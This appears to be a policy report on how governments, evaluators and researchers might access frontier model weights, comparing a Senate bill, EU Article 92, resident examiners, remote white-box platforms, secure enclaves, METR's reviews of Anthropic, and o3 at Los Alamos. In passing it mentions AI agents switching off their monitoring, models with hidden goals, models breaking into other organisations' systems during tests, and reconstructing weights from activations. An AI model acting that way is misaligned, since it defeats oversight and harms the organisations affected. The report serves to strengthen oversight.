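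The Senate bill does not require the department to secure what it receives. Its opening statement calls for a "secure testing and evaluation program", but the operative sections set no security standard, don't limit who may handle the weights and give no date for deleting them. General federal rules on computer security and trade secrets would still apply, though they were not written for frontier weights. The bill also provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out, so the department would have to guard the weights using its existing budget.

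The bill would add at least one holder of the weights, the department itself. It would add more if several laboratories kept copies, or if the department gave copies to the outside assessors that the bill directs it to use where feasible.

Counting how many parties hold each model understates the danger of storing many models in one place. Suppose five developers each have a 2% yearly risk of losing their weights, and the department keeps copies from all five at a site with a 0.5% risk. The developers together lose an average of 0.1 models a year, and the government site adds 0.025, an increase of a quarter. But each year there is a one in 200 chance of a break-in at the site that could take all five models. Without the site, a rival would need five separate thefts to get them all in the same year, and the chance of that is about three in a billion if thefts are independent.

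The department would also have to develop options for overseeing any future superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". A developer might reasonably worry that supplying its weights for testing would make it easier for the government to take over its business.

As of June 2026, the only action on the bill was its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to the bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Unless Congress passes the bill, it lapses in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, has her own plan, based on mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

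### Article 92: as much access as the evaluation needs

The EU already has a legal power to inspect models. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the documents it has requested don't settle the matter, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". APIs let outside programs call a model.

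That sentence doesn't mention weights, and a reader could take it to allow only remote testing and reading some code. But the implementing rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), list "access to model weights" among the possible forms of access, along with access to the machines that host the model and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is answering. Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Developers had some warning, because *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that the draft already covered weights and hosting infrastructure.

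The implementing regulation doesn't specify whether access to weights means opening the file on the developer's machines or receiving a copy. It does require the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and Article 92 of the AI Act requires each request to state its purpose and reasons. The Commission would therefore have to explain why it needed a copy. The Senate bill would not require the Energy Department to do so in advance. The bill also lacks the security duties in Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires authorities to request only what is strictly necessary, protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it. The implementing regulation extends these duties to any independent experts the Commission appoints.

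Most evaluations would probably not increase the number of parties holding the weights. If the Commission took a copy, it would become a new holder, as would each outside expert who received one.

Under the regulation, the Commission may require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the developer can't learn the test questions. It may do this only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. But companies also use logs to notice when someone with legitimate access is copying the weights. A sensible compromise would be to hide the content of the questions while still recording how much data leaves the developer's systems.

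Article 92 has applied since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*), and the regulation entered into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Because the power is only four months old, the legal texts are a better guide to it than practice.

### Resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* appeared in November 2026 and names no author. It is a policy outline without bill text, so it has no legal force and leaves many details open. It proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree within six months on a scale of AI hazards, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. The scale is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens.

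Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with "full access to facilities and models". They would review a model's safeguards during development and test whether those safeguards match the model's risks and protect it from theft and misuse. The outline limits them to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions.

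Federal bank regulators already keep dedicated teams of examiners for the largest American banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Federal rules require a plant's owner to give these inspectors the same access as regular employees, and forbid staff to announce that an inspector has arrived. The 2026 framework adds the example of the Pentagon, which stations staff in contractors' factories to oversee weapons production.

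Resident examiners add no holders, because the weights stay where they are, but they increase the number of insiders whom a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit. Ten examiners at each of five companies would add fifty such people, although a company can restrict what examiners may copy, as it should for its own staff.

Several frontier developers have accepted a voluntary version of the idea. In September 2026 their heads committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, welcomed the commitment but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

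Who employs the examiners affects how freely they can report. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require each very large developer to retain a government-licensed verification organisation (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). A verifier that depends on its client for business has a reason to be lenient. The open letter in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, therefore asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government should do the checks first because no independent private market for them exists yet.

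### What each inspector would find

Test scores mean little if the developer has trained the model on the questions. Of the three texts, only the Senate bill expressly lists training data, which the Energy Department could search for its own questions without revealing them to the company. Evaluators working on the company's machines can do a similar search, but they have to bring their secret questions onto those machines. The department could also keep the model and, without the company knowing, test it again two years later when someone discovers a new way around its safeguards.

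A government copy can't show whether customers get the same model that the company submitted. The Commission could check by examining the live service on the machines that host it. A resident examiner could do the same, so it is hard to name anything that only the Commission would learn. The Commission's advantage is that it already has the legal power to make this check.

Some risks don't show up in the model file or the public service. An AI agent doing research inside the company might switch off the software that monitors it, and managers might decide to carry on because the launch is close. A resident examiner could read the incident report or hear about it from an engineer, while the Energy Department and the Commission would have to know enough to ask about it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that the risks depend on how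 developers use and govern their models internally, while most outside testing has used external interfaces. It recommends starting with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

Examiners may not know about a project at another site, and after years in the same building they may come to see things as the company does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates its resident inspectors after some years because of this second risk.

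### If the company deceives or stalls

| | Senate bill | Article 92 | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for access | None in the text | Set in each decision | None in the text |
| Penalty for refusal | At least $1 million a day | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None specified |
| Effect on release | No deployment until the developer complies | The Commission can keep a model off the EU market in urgent cases | None specified |

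The Senate bill has the harshest penalties for a company that stalls. Its minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, and the ban on deployment would cost a large developer much more. But the ban depends only on compliance, so a developer that took part and handed over everything could release its model regardless of what the tests found.

The EU procedure is slower. Before fining a developer, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation lets the Commission act sooner, including by "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". To do so, the Commission needs initial evidence of an infringement, which may be hard to get from a company that is refusing access. The order would also apply only within the EU.

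The framework is weakest here, partly because it compares AI developers with banks and nuclear plants. A bank or a plant that locked out its examiners could lose its licence. AI developers have no such licence, and the framework doesn't propose one. Its part on defence AI suggests civil liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, but the liability is for "resulting harm", so the penalty would come after the damage that examiners are supposed to prevent. Even examiners of licensed companies can act too slowly. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023 concluded that supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

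The Senate bill looks less effective against deception. A dishonest developer could send the Energy Department an earlier, weaker version of the model, and the department's scientists would test the wrong one. Lying to federal officials is a crime, but the government has to discover the lie before it can prosecute. An on-site examiner can watch engineers load a file into the public service and check that its hash matches that of the file under test. Deceiving a resident team for months would also take the cooperation of many employees, any of whom might reveal it.

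### The case for a power to demand weights

Supporters of legal compulsion distrust arrangements that companies can end. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". That is a good reason to make inspection mandatory, but it leaves open whether inspectors need the weights, since a law can compel a company to allow inspection on its premises as easily as to hand over the weights.

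A power to demand weights would give the government more leverage, because a developer that would rather host examiners than send its most valuable file to a government laboratory has a strong reason to cooperate with them. The government might never have to use the power, in which case it would not add another holder of the weights. But this works only if the demand is a last resort, and the Senate bill would let the department start with it. Fines and a ban on deployment also give leverage, without creating another copy to steal.

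A government copy also lets the department test the model at any time without warning, so the developer couldn't prepare, tighten a filter or route the questions to a more cautious version. On-site inspection can come close to this, because examiners who are always in the building don't have to announce a test. The nuclear rule against warning colleagues could apply to AI companies too, and the EU's power over logging would keep the developer from studying the questions afterwards.

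Independence from the company's tools is the best of the three arguments. An evaluator who works through the developer's interface may run into speed limits, missing functions or errors, and can't always tell whether these are deliberate. With a copy, the government can choose its own software, but it must also know how to run the model well. A badly configured copy performs worse than the original, which could make a dangerous model look safe. This is presumably why the Senate bill also lets the department ask for the developer's software, though using it would make the evaluation less independent. Evaluators working on site could run their own testing programs directly on the developer's chips. The EU regulation supports this by forbidding constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation" and by letting the Commission set minimum speeds.

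On-site inspection therefore provides most of what the power to demand weights is meant to provide, and GovAI adds that it can give deep access under stronger security controls. Inspection fails if the company refuses to let anyone in, but a company that defies an inspection law would probably defy a demand for its weights too. Under either law, the government would then need a court order, and perhaps agents to carry it out. Once the agents controlled the building, the government could test the model there, provided enough staff stayed to run it.

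A copy would be more useful against a developer that cooperates at first and later stops. The government could keep testing the version it had, though not the newer models that would matter more by then. Congress could allow this without creating a permanent store of every developer's weights, by letting the department demand a copy only after a developer had obstructed an on-site inspection. The department would have to keep the copy at one named laboratory and delete it when the evaluation ended. Only the disputed model's weights would then have an additional holder, and only for a few weeks or months.

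## Independent research on models that stay with their developers

Inspectors usually have a set question and a deadline. Independent researchers ask more open questions, such as why a model behaves as it does or whether a developer's published finding is true, and may spend months on one model. Answering many of these questions requires white-box access, and few people outside the developers have that for closed models. Remote platforms can provide most of this access without giving anyone a copy of the weights. Keeping the experiment secret from the developer is harder, and nobody has yet publicly demonstrated this kind of research on the largest models.

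### What researchers do beyond a release test

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns one long list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers, called activations, exist only while the model runs and are not in the weights file, so a researcher needs a running model and permission to insert code that records them.

Researchers can use activations to train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a particular piece of information in them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can only compare the answers that conservative and liberal users get. A researcher with the activations can train a probe to tell the two kinds of user apart. If the probe fails, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adjust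 its answers to the user's politics, although a better probe might have succeeded. If the probe works, the model has the information but may not be using it. The researcher can test this by changing those activations in the middle of a run and checking whether the answer changes.

A model with a hidden goal may not reveal it when asked, so researchers combine questioning with other methods. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it. The fourth team, which could only query the model and had no training data, did not. Because that team lacked both, the exercise doesn't show how much of the difference came from access to the weights.

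Researchers also change a model's weights to see how its behaviour changes. They may switch off one component to learn what it does, or fine-tune the model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning can take far more hardware than running the model. A common method of retraining every weight needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so retraining a model with one trillion weights would take about 200 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 13 to run it at one byte per weight. Researchers often avoid needing this much hardware by adding a small set of new weights and training only those.

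To reproduce a developer's claim about a finished model, researchers need the same model version, prompts and settings. Claims about training are harder to check, and the final weights alone are not enough. If a developer reports that a certain kind of training data made its model more honest, an outsider needs the data, the training code, versions of the model from before and after, and perhaps enough chips to repeat the training.

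### The 2024 argument for deeper access

When Casper and colleagues published their paper, outside audits of the leading models had, as far as the public knew, relied on black-box access and a limited set of documents. The paper is the usual starting point for the argument that auditors need more access. A model can receive so many different inputs that testers must guess which ones matter. Testers who see only the final answer can't tell the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't prove that none exists without further assumptions.

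White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient because researchers can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each number in the input would affect the output. They can then change the input in whichever direction brings the model closer to failure. This works well for images but is harder for text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. For text, researchers may alter the model's activations instead.

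Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access to models, but not for handing over the weights. They define "de facto white-box" access as the ability to run any process on a model without being able to copy its weights. In their comparison, this allows every technique for examining the model itself, including gradient attacks, the study of internal mechanisms and fine-tuning. Full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights. They propose providing the deeper access through special interfaces or in secure rooms at the developer's offices, backed by confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

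They also ask for what they call outside-the-box access, meaning access to the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests. Having the weights would not provide any of these.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that this carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. It does not say when auditors need more. Black-box access may well be enough for a narrow question, such as whether a model gives dangerous instructions to ordinary users, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a model has a hidden goal.

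### Sending the experiment to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers run white-box experiments on models they don't hold. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the service and NNsight, the software researchers use to write experiments for it.

They also surveyed 184 papers about the internals of AI models. Of those published since February 2023, about 61% studied models that scored below 40% on a common test of knowledge, even though much better open models were available. The better models were free to download but expensive to run, and many researchers would face the same expense with a free copy of a closed model.

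A researcher using NDIF first downloads an outline of the model that includes its layers but not its weights. They then write a short program that specifies which activations to read, what to calculate from them, which values to change and which results to keep. NNsight converts the program into a list of linked steps, called an intervention graph, and sends this to NDIF as text along with the prompt, instead of running the program on the researcher's computer.

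NDIF already has the model loaded. A large model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, is spread over many chips. Each group of chips receives the whole graph but handles only its own part of the model. The server runs the model on the prompt and carries out the researcher's steps at the chosen points. The changes apply only to that run, so many researchers can share one loaded model without affecting each other's work.

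The server returns only the results that the researcher marked for saving. In one example, which takes three lines of code, the researcher gives a small Llama model the words "The truth is the" and sets three of its artificial neurons to a high value. The server returns the model's scores for the next word, and the most likely word becomes something like "lie" instead of "truth".

Researchers can also use NNsight to calculate gradients, update weights and run training loops, so it covers most of the white-box methods described above. Sending an experiment over the network adds about the same delay whatever the model's size. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NDIF was faster overall than loading a private copy when the model had three billion weights or more.

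NDIF hosts only open models, but its designers say that companies could offer the same service for closed ones. Anthropic has built a similar system, Garçon, which lets its own researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs any code a researcher writes, so each user needs a separate running copy of the model for safety. A service for outside researchers would do better to accept only a fixed set of operations, as NDIF does, because the host can then check each experiment before running it.

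### How results can reveal the weights

A host for closed models would have to refuse any request to return the weights themselves. That isn't enough, because a researcher can work out the weights from the activations. In its simplest form, a layer multiplies an input list x by a grid of weights W to produce an output list y:

y = Wx

If the researcher sets the first number in x to 1 and all the others to 0, y is the first column of W. Moving the 1 to the second position gives the second column, and so on. If x has 10,000 numbers, 10,000 measurements reveal all of W. A researcher who can only observe the layer can do nearly the same by recording 10,000 sufficiently different inputs with their outputs and solving for W. Real layers include other operations and rounding errors, which complicate this but don't rule it out.

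Casper and colleagues warn of this danger, though they think that revealing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose a significant security risk. To steal the whole model, a researcher would have to copy out about as much data as the weights file contains. At two bytes per weight, a 10,000 by 10,000 grid of weights takes up 200 megabytes, while a model with one trillion weights takes up two terabytes. Stealing that model would take 200 days if the host let out ten gigabytes a day, and more than 500 years if it let out ten megabytes a day.

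A daily limit of ten megabytes would be enough for an experiment that returns one score per prompt, since a million scores take up about four megabytes. A researcher who wants raw activations could take only 500 lists of 10,000 numbers a day, because each list takes up 20 kilobytes. That researcher would have to do more of the analysis on the host's machines and take away only the conclusions, which NDIF already supports as a way to avoid slow transfers. The limit would also have to apply to all users of a model together, because otherwise several users could each take part of the model.

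A host could still reject harmless experiments, especially if the host is the developer. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process in which the developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides.

### A trial that hid the questions from the developer

On a platform that the developer runs, the developer can read every experiment. A secure enclave, in which chips encrypt the data they are processing, could prevent this. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small pilot that OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The pilot used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds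 of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used unpublished questions to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model and one of Google DeepMind's smaller ones. One set of questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. These questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted them and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

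In the trial's design, one party rents a machine and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege. Both parties then check the hardware-signed attestation of the software inside. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its questions and testing code. Each side reviews the other's code and may black out parts of its own. An automatic check is meant to confirm that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. The enclave runs the test only after both sides approve. It then sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

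Google hasn't published the model's size, but the trial used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. If the whole model was in that memory at two bytes per weight, it had fewer than 40 billion weights. The slowdown was supposedly below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia's own 2023 account of the chip, not from the trial. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

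The trial fell short of its design in an important way, because some of the model's software remained closed to inspection and outside the automatic check. Google's engineers could not practically rebuild all of it from open components, and AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation, so evaluators who wanted to hide their questions from Google had to trust it to some extent. Using another company's cloud would reduce this problem, but that company might also come to hold the weights if the enclave's protections failed.

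The security firm CENSUS tested a similar combination of Intel and Nvidia hardware on Google's cloud and reported in *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* that the basic isolation and attestation worked as intended but that some weaknesses needed fixing. *Attestable Audits* (2025) noted that enclaves of this kind did not yet support several graphics chips working together, which the largest models need. The 2024 pilot's organisers also warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

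*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) argues that double-blind evaluation is particularly important for sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or those run by government bodies. That seems right for tests that only involve putting questions to the model, as in the 2026 trial. Researchers could also read activations inside an enclave, but the results could then reveal the weights, so the developer would want to control what leaves the enclave. The developer would also still have to approve the code. An enclave can hide an experiment's data from the developer, but under this design the developer can still refuse the experiment.

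### What limited METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. On 20 October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

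The review was limited mainly by a lack of internal evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which gave them the company's account of its tests and monitoring but not the records behind it. Even so, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They described their review as "relatively lightweight", so more time might have helped, but it would not have given them the missing records. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

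White-box access would have helped with part of the work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR could have tested this claim on the models, remotely or at Anthropic's offices. But the report also relies on claims about how Anthropic trained the models and whether its monitoring would catch harmful behaviour. To check those, METR would need training records, logs and conversations with staff, none of which come with the weights.

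Logs had already proved useful that summer. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident. The break-in had happened in January, and studying the model's weights would not have revealed it.

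METR's access has since improved. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment, desks and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions but can still redact some sensitive findings.

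Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

The public saw much less of the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers could not check the reasoning. Redactions were lighter in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February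 to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and stated that, apart from noted exceptions, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

METR therefore lacked internal evidence in October and needed permission to publish in November. A copy of the weights would have solved neither problem, and a developer would probably have attached confidentiality terms to the copy as well.

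### What a separate copy would add

The best remaining argument for a separate copy is that researchers shouldn't depend on the company they are studying. A developer has limited chips and can decide how much computing time outsiders get. It can read their experiments and refuse the ones that might embarrass it. It can also withdraw an old model, which prevents anyone outside the company from repeating the research on it.

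A copy of the weights does little to relieve a shortage of computing power, because whoever holds it still needs chips to use it. A government that can afford 200 H100s for a fine-tuning study could instead reserve the same capacity at the cloud company that already runs the model, without adding another holder of the weights. The copy would help only if the developer refused to make capacity available at any price.

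A developer's refusal to grant access is a more serious problem. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes how even a government institute that had tested the company's earlier models could be denied access to a new one. An enclave doesn't solve this if the developer must approve each experiment. A law or contract could solve it by letting the developer object only on stated grounds, such as a risk of leaking the weights, and giving someone else the final decision.

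Researchers can do much of this work on open models without asking anyone's permission. They can develop probes, study how fine-tuning removes safeguards and check general claims about how language models work. Some results carry over to closed models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open models. But a study of Llama can't establish whether Claude has a hidden goal, and the best open models trail the best closed ones.

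For studying a particular closed model, a neutral host would be better than giving each research group a copy. The host could be a university consortium, a national laboratory or a cloud company that already has the weights. It would run approved researchers' experiments on the model and limit the results it returns, much as NDIF does for open models. Only one more organisation would hold the weights, or none if the cloud company were the host. However, NDIF admits only users whom a model's provider has authorised. A neutral host would have to choose its own users, because otherwise the developer could still veto who studies its model.

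The host would see the experiments instead of the developer. Most academic researchers could accept this, since they intend to publish anyway. A government studying a model's internals with secret methods would need a host with security clearances, at least until enclaves can handle white-box research on full-size models. That could justify keeping a copy of the weights at one cleared laboratory, where other agencies would send their experiments.

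Preserving old models is the easiest need to meet. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that promise doesn't oblige the company to let anyone use them. An outside archive could store an encrypted copy on a few drives while someone else kept the key. The archive would not have a usable copy until a researcher had a good reason to run the model, and by then newer models would probably have made the old one much less attractive to steal.

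## An OpenAI model on a government supercomputer at Los Alamos

Nuclear-weapons scientists want to use frontier models, but much of their work involves documents that are not allowed to leave a classified network. In 2025 OpenAI sent the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where they run on a government supercomputer called Venado. The scientists needed a copy of the model inside their network, but someone other than the government could have controlled that copy for the uses made public so far.

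### From the agreement to the launch

OpenAI announced the deal on 30 January 2025 in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. It said it would work with Microsoft, its preferred supplier of computing power, to put o1 or another o-series model on the Venado supercomputer. The o-series were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Scientists at Los Alamos would share the model with two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. All three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons.

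On the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado would move to a classified network. The supercomputer had opened in April 2024 for unclassified science, but the laboratory had always planned the move, according to its *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025).

The weights arrived in May 2025. An OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought them in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Its reporter, Joshua Keating, visited the laboratory the following January and does not name a source for this detail. The detail is still plausible because the machine was about to lose its outside connections and a single drive can hold even a model with a trillion weights.

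On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to the classified network "earlier this year". Vox reports that the move happened in August and that scientists had used Venado for a wide range of research before then. If that research included o3, the laboratory held a copy of the model for up to three months while doing work that required only remote access.

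### What the scientists use it for

The laboratory said the work planned for Venado includes studying how plutonium ages and ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats. Plutonium forms the explosive core of a nuclear warhead. As it decays, it damages its own crystal structure and builds up helium, which could change how the metal behaves after several decades. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so scientists have to use old test results, laboratory experiments and simulations to judge whether an old core would still work.

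A reasoning model could help by reading old reports, writing analysis software and suggesting experiments. Other programs run the simulations. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that scientists could give a simulated weapon a "disease" and blow it up in a thousand ways. He was describing simulations run on Venado, which don't depend on o3. Mike Lang, who heads the laboratory's National Security AI Office, hoped that AI could use secret data to find safer explosives and make weapon components cheaper to manufacture.

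Searching archives may be the task best suited to a language model. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* describes plans to search decades of classified experiments and weapons tests, along with unclassified research that exists only in handwritten notes, paper files or photographic film. The Genesis Mission is a federal programme, launched in November 2025, to speed up science with AI. Seven of its first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security.

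Outsiders can't measure how much o3 has helped, since most of the results would be secret too. But Grider said that demand was overwhelming from the start and that people had grown dependent on the tool surprisingly fast.

### Why the model had to go to the data

US law treats information about the design and production of nuclear weapons as Restricted Data. According to PolicyRisk, an online guide to regulation, such information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret without any official having to decide so. A physicist who asks a model why a warhead component fails may therefore reveal a secret in the question, and the answer may be secret as soon as the model produces it. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 452.8* (2011) adds controls for nuclear-weapon data to the ordinary rules for classified information.

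As with secret test questions, a scientist who sent such material to OpenAI's ordinary servers would disclose it to people without clearance for nuclear secrets.

Less sensitive work doesn't face this obstacle. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) gave employees a chatbot in May 2024 for sensitive but unclassified questions. By January 2025, months before the weights reached Venado, the national laboratories were regularly using OpenAI models for hundreds of applications. A scientist might therefore need Venado for only some questions and use an ordinary service for the rest.

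Using the model for classified questions requires a copy inside the classified network, but not at every site. Scientists at Livermore and Sandia can use the Los Alamos copy remotely over that network, without their labs holding the weights. Sharing one copy also means the weights need guarding at two fewer sites.

### Whether a cloud company could have held the copy

Triad National Security, a private company, manages Los Alamos for the NNSA, so in one sense a contractor already holds the model. The government trusts Triad's employees with the weapons data and the supercomputer. A cloud company with cleared staff could in principle do the same job in its own classified data centre.

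That would have been difficult in 2025. Federal News Network's *Cloud Exchange 2022* (2022) describes an early NNSA trial of a private Microsoft cloud on a classified network, when the market for such services was still young. NNSA (2026) did not announce the first cloud environment authorised agency-wide for data that is both Secret and Restricted until 30 June 2026. That environment was built with Amazon Web Services.

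Venado was already available and had plenty of chips, which are often scarce on classified networks. It has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each with at least 96 gigabytes of fast memory. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on 11 of those chips. Venado was therefore a sensible choice, even though the work did not require a government-owned machine.

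Since mid-2026, a classified copy held by a contractor has looked workable for much of this research. The new authorisation covers data up to the Secret level, so any Top Secret material would need a different system. Unless Amazon already had the developer's weights, this arrangement would add one holder, as the copy at Los Alamos did.

The best argument for keeping the model on the supercomputer is that it would be close to the simulation software. An AI agent could start a simulation, read the result and adjust the next one. But the agent needs to exchange only commands and summaries with the simulation, so it could run in a cloud on the same classified network. In *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (December 2025), the NNSA asked companies about both cloud platforms and ways to connect AI to its classified supercomputers.

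### What is public about control of the copy

OpenAI and the laboratory have disclosed much more about who uses the model than about who controls it.

| Question | Public information |
|---|---|
| Who can run the model? | Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia |
| Who can copy or extract the weights? | Not disclosed |
| Who can inspect or retrain the model? | Not disclosed |
| What may OpenAI's staff do? | Cleared researchers advise on safety; somebody reviews proposed uses |
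| Can OpenAI require deletion or replacement? | Not disclosed |

For nuclear-security work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and consultations with its cleared researchers. It did not say whether it could refuse a use or only give advice. OpenAI disclosed more about its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, it quoted contract language on law enforcement and promised that its cleared engineers would help the government, with cleared safety researchers also involved.

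"Run-only" fairly describes how scientists use the copy on Venado. They type questions at their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. But the laboratory's administrators control the hardware and may be able to reach the weights file. Encryption could stop them, or a contract could forbid them to open it, but neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has disclosed which protections apply.

Venado's hardware would probably also allow retraining, since even retraining every weight of a trillion-weight model would take only a small share of its chips. The government might therefore have nearly full custody in practice, limited only by a contract, or it might have a sealed copy that it can only run.

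The NNSA is interested in altering models. In December 2025 it asked model developers, cloud providers and others about training and fine-tuning in classified settings, and about combining general-purpose AI with its own data (NNSA, 2025). The request doesn't show that anyone has retrained o3. Vox's remark that old nuclear test results are now training data for AI doesn't show this either, because the laboratories also build their own specialised models and may be using the results to train those.

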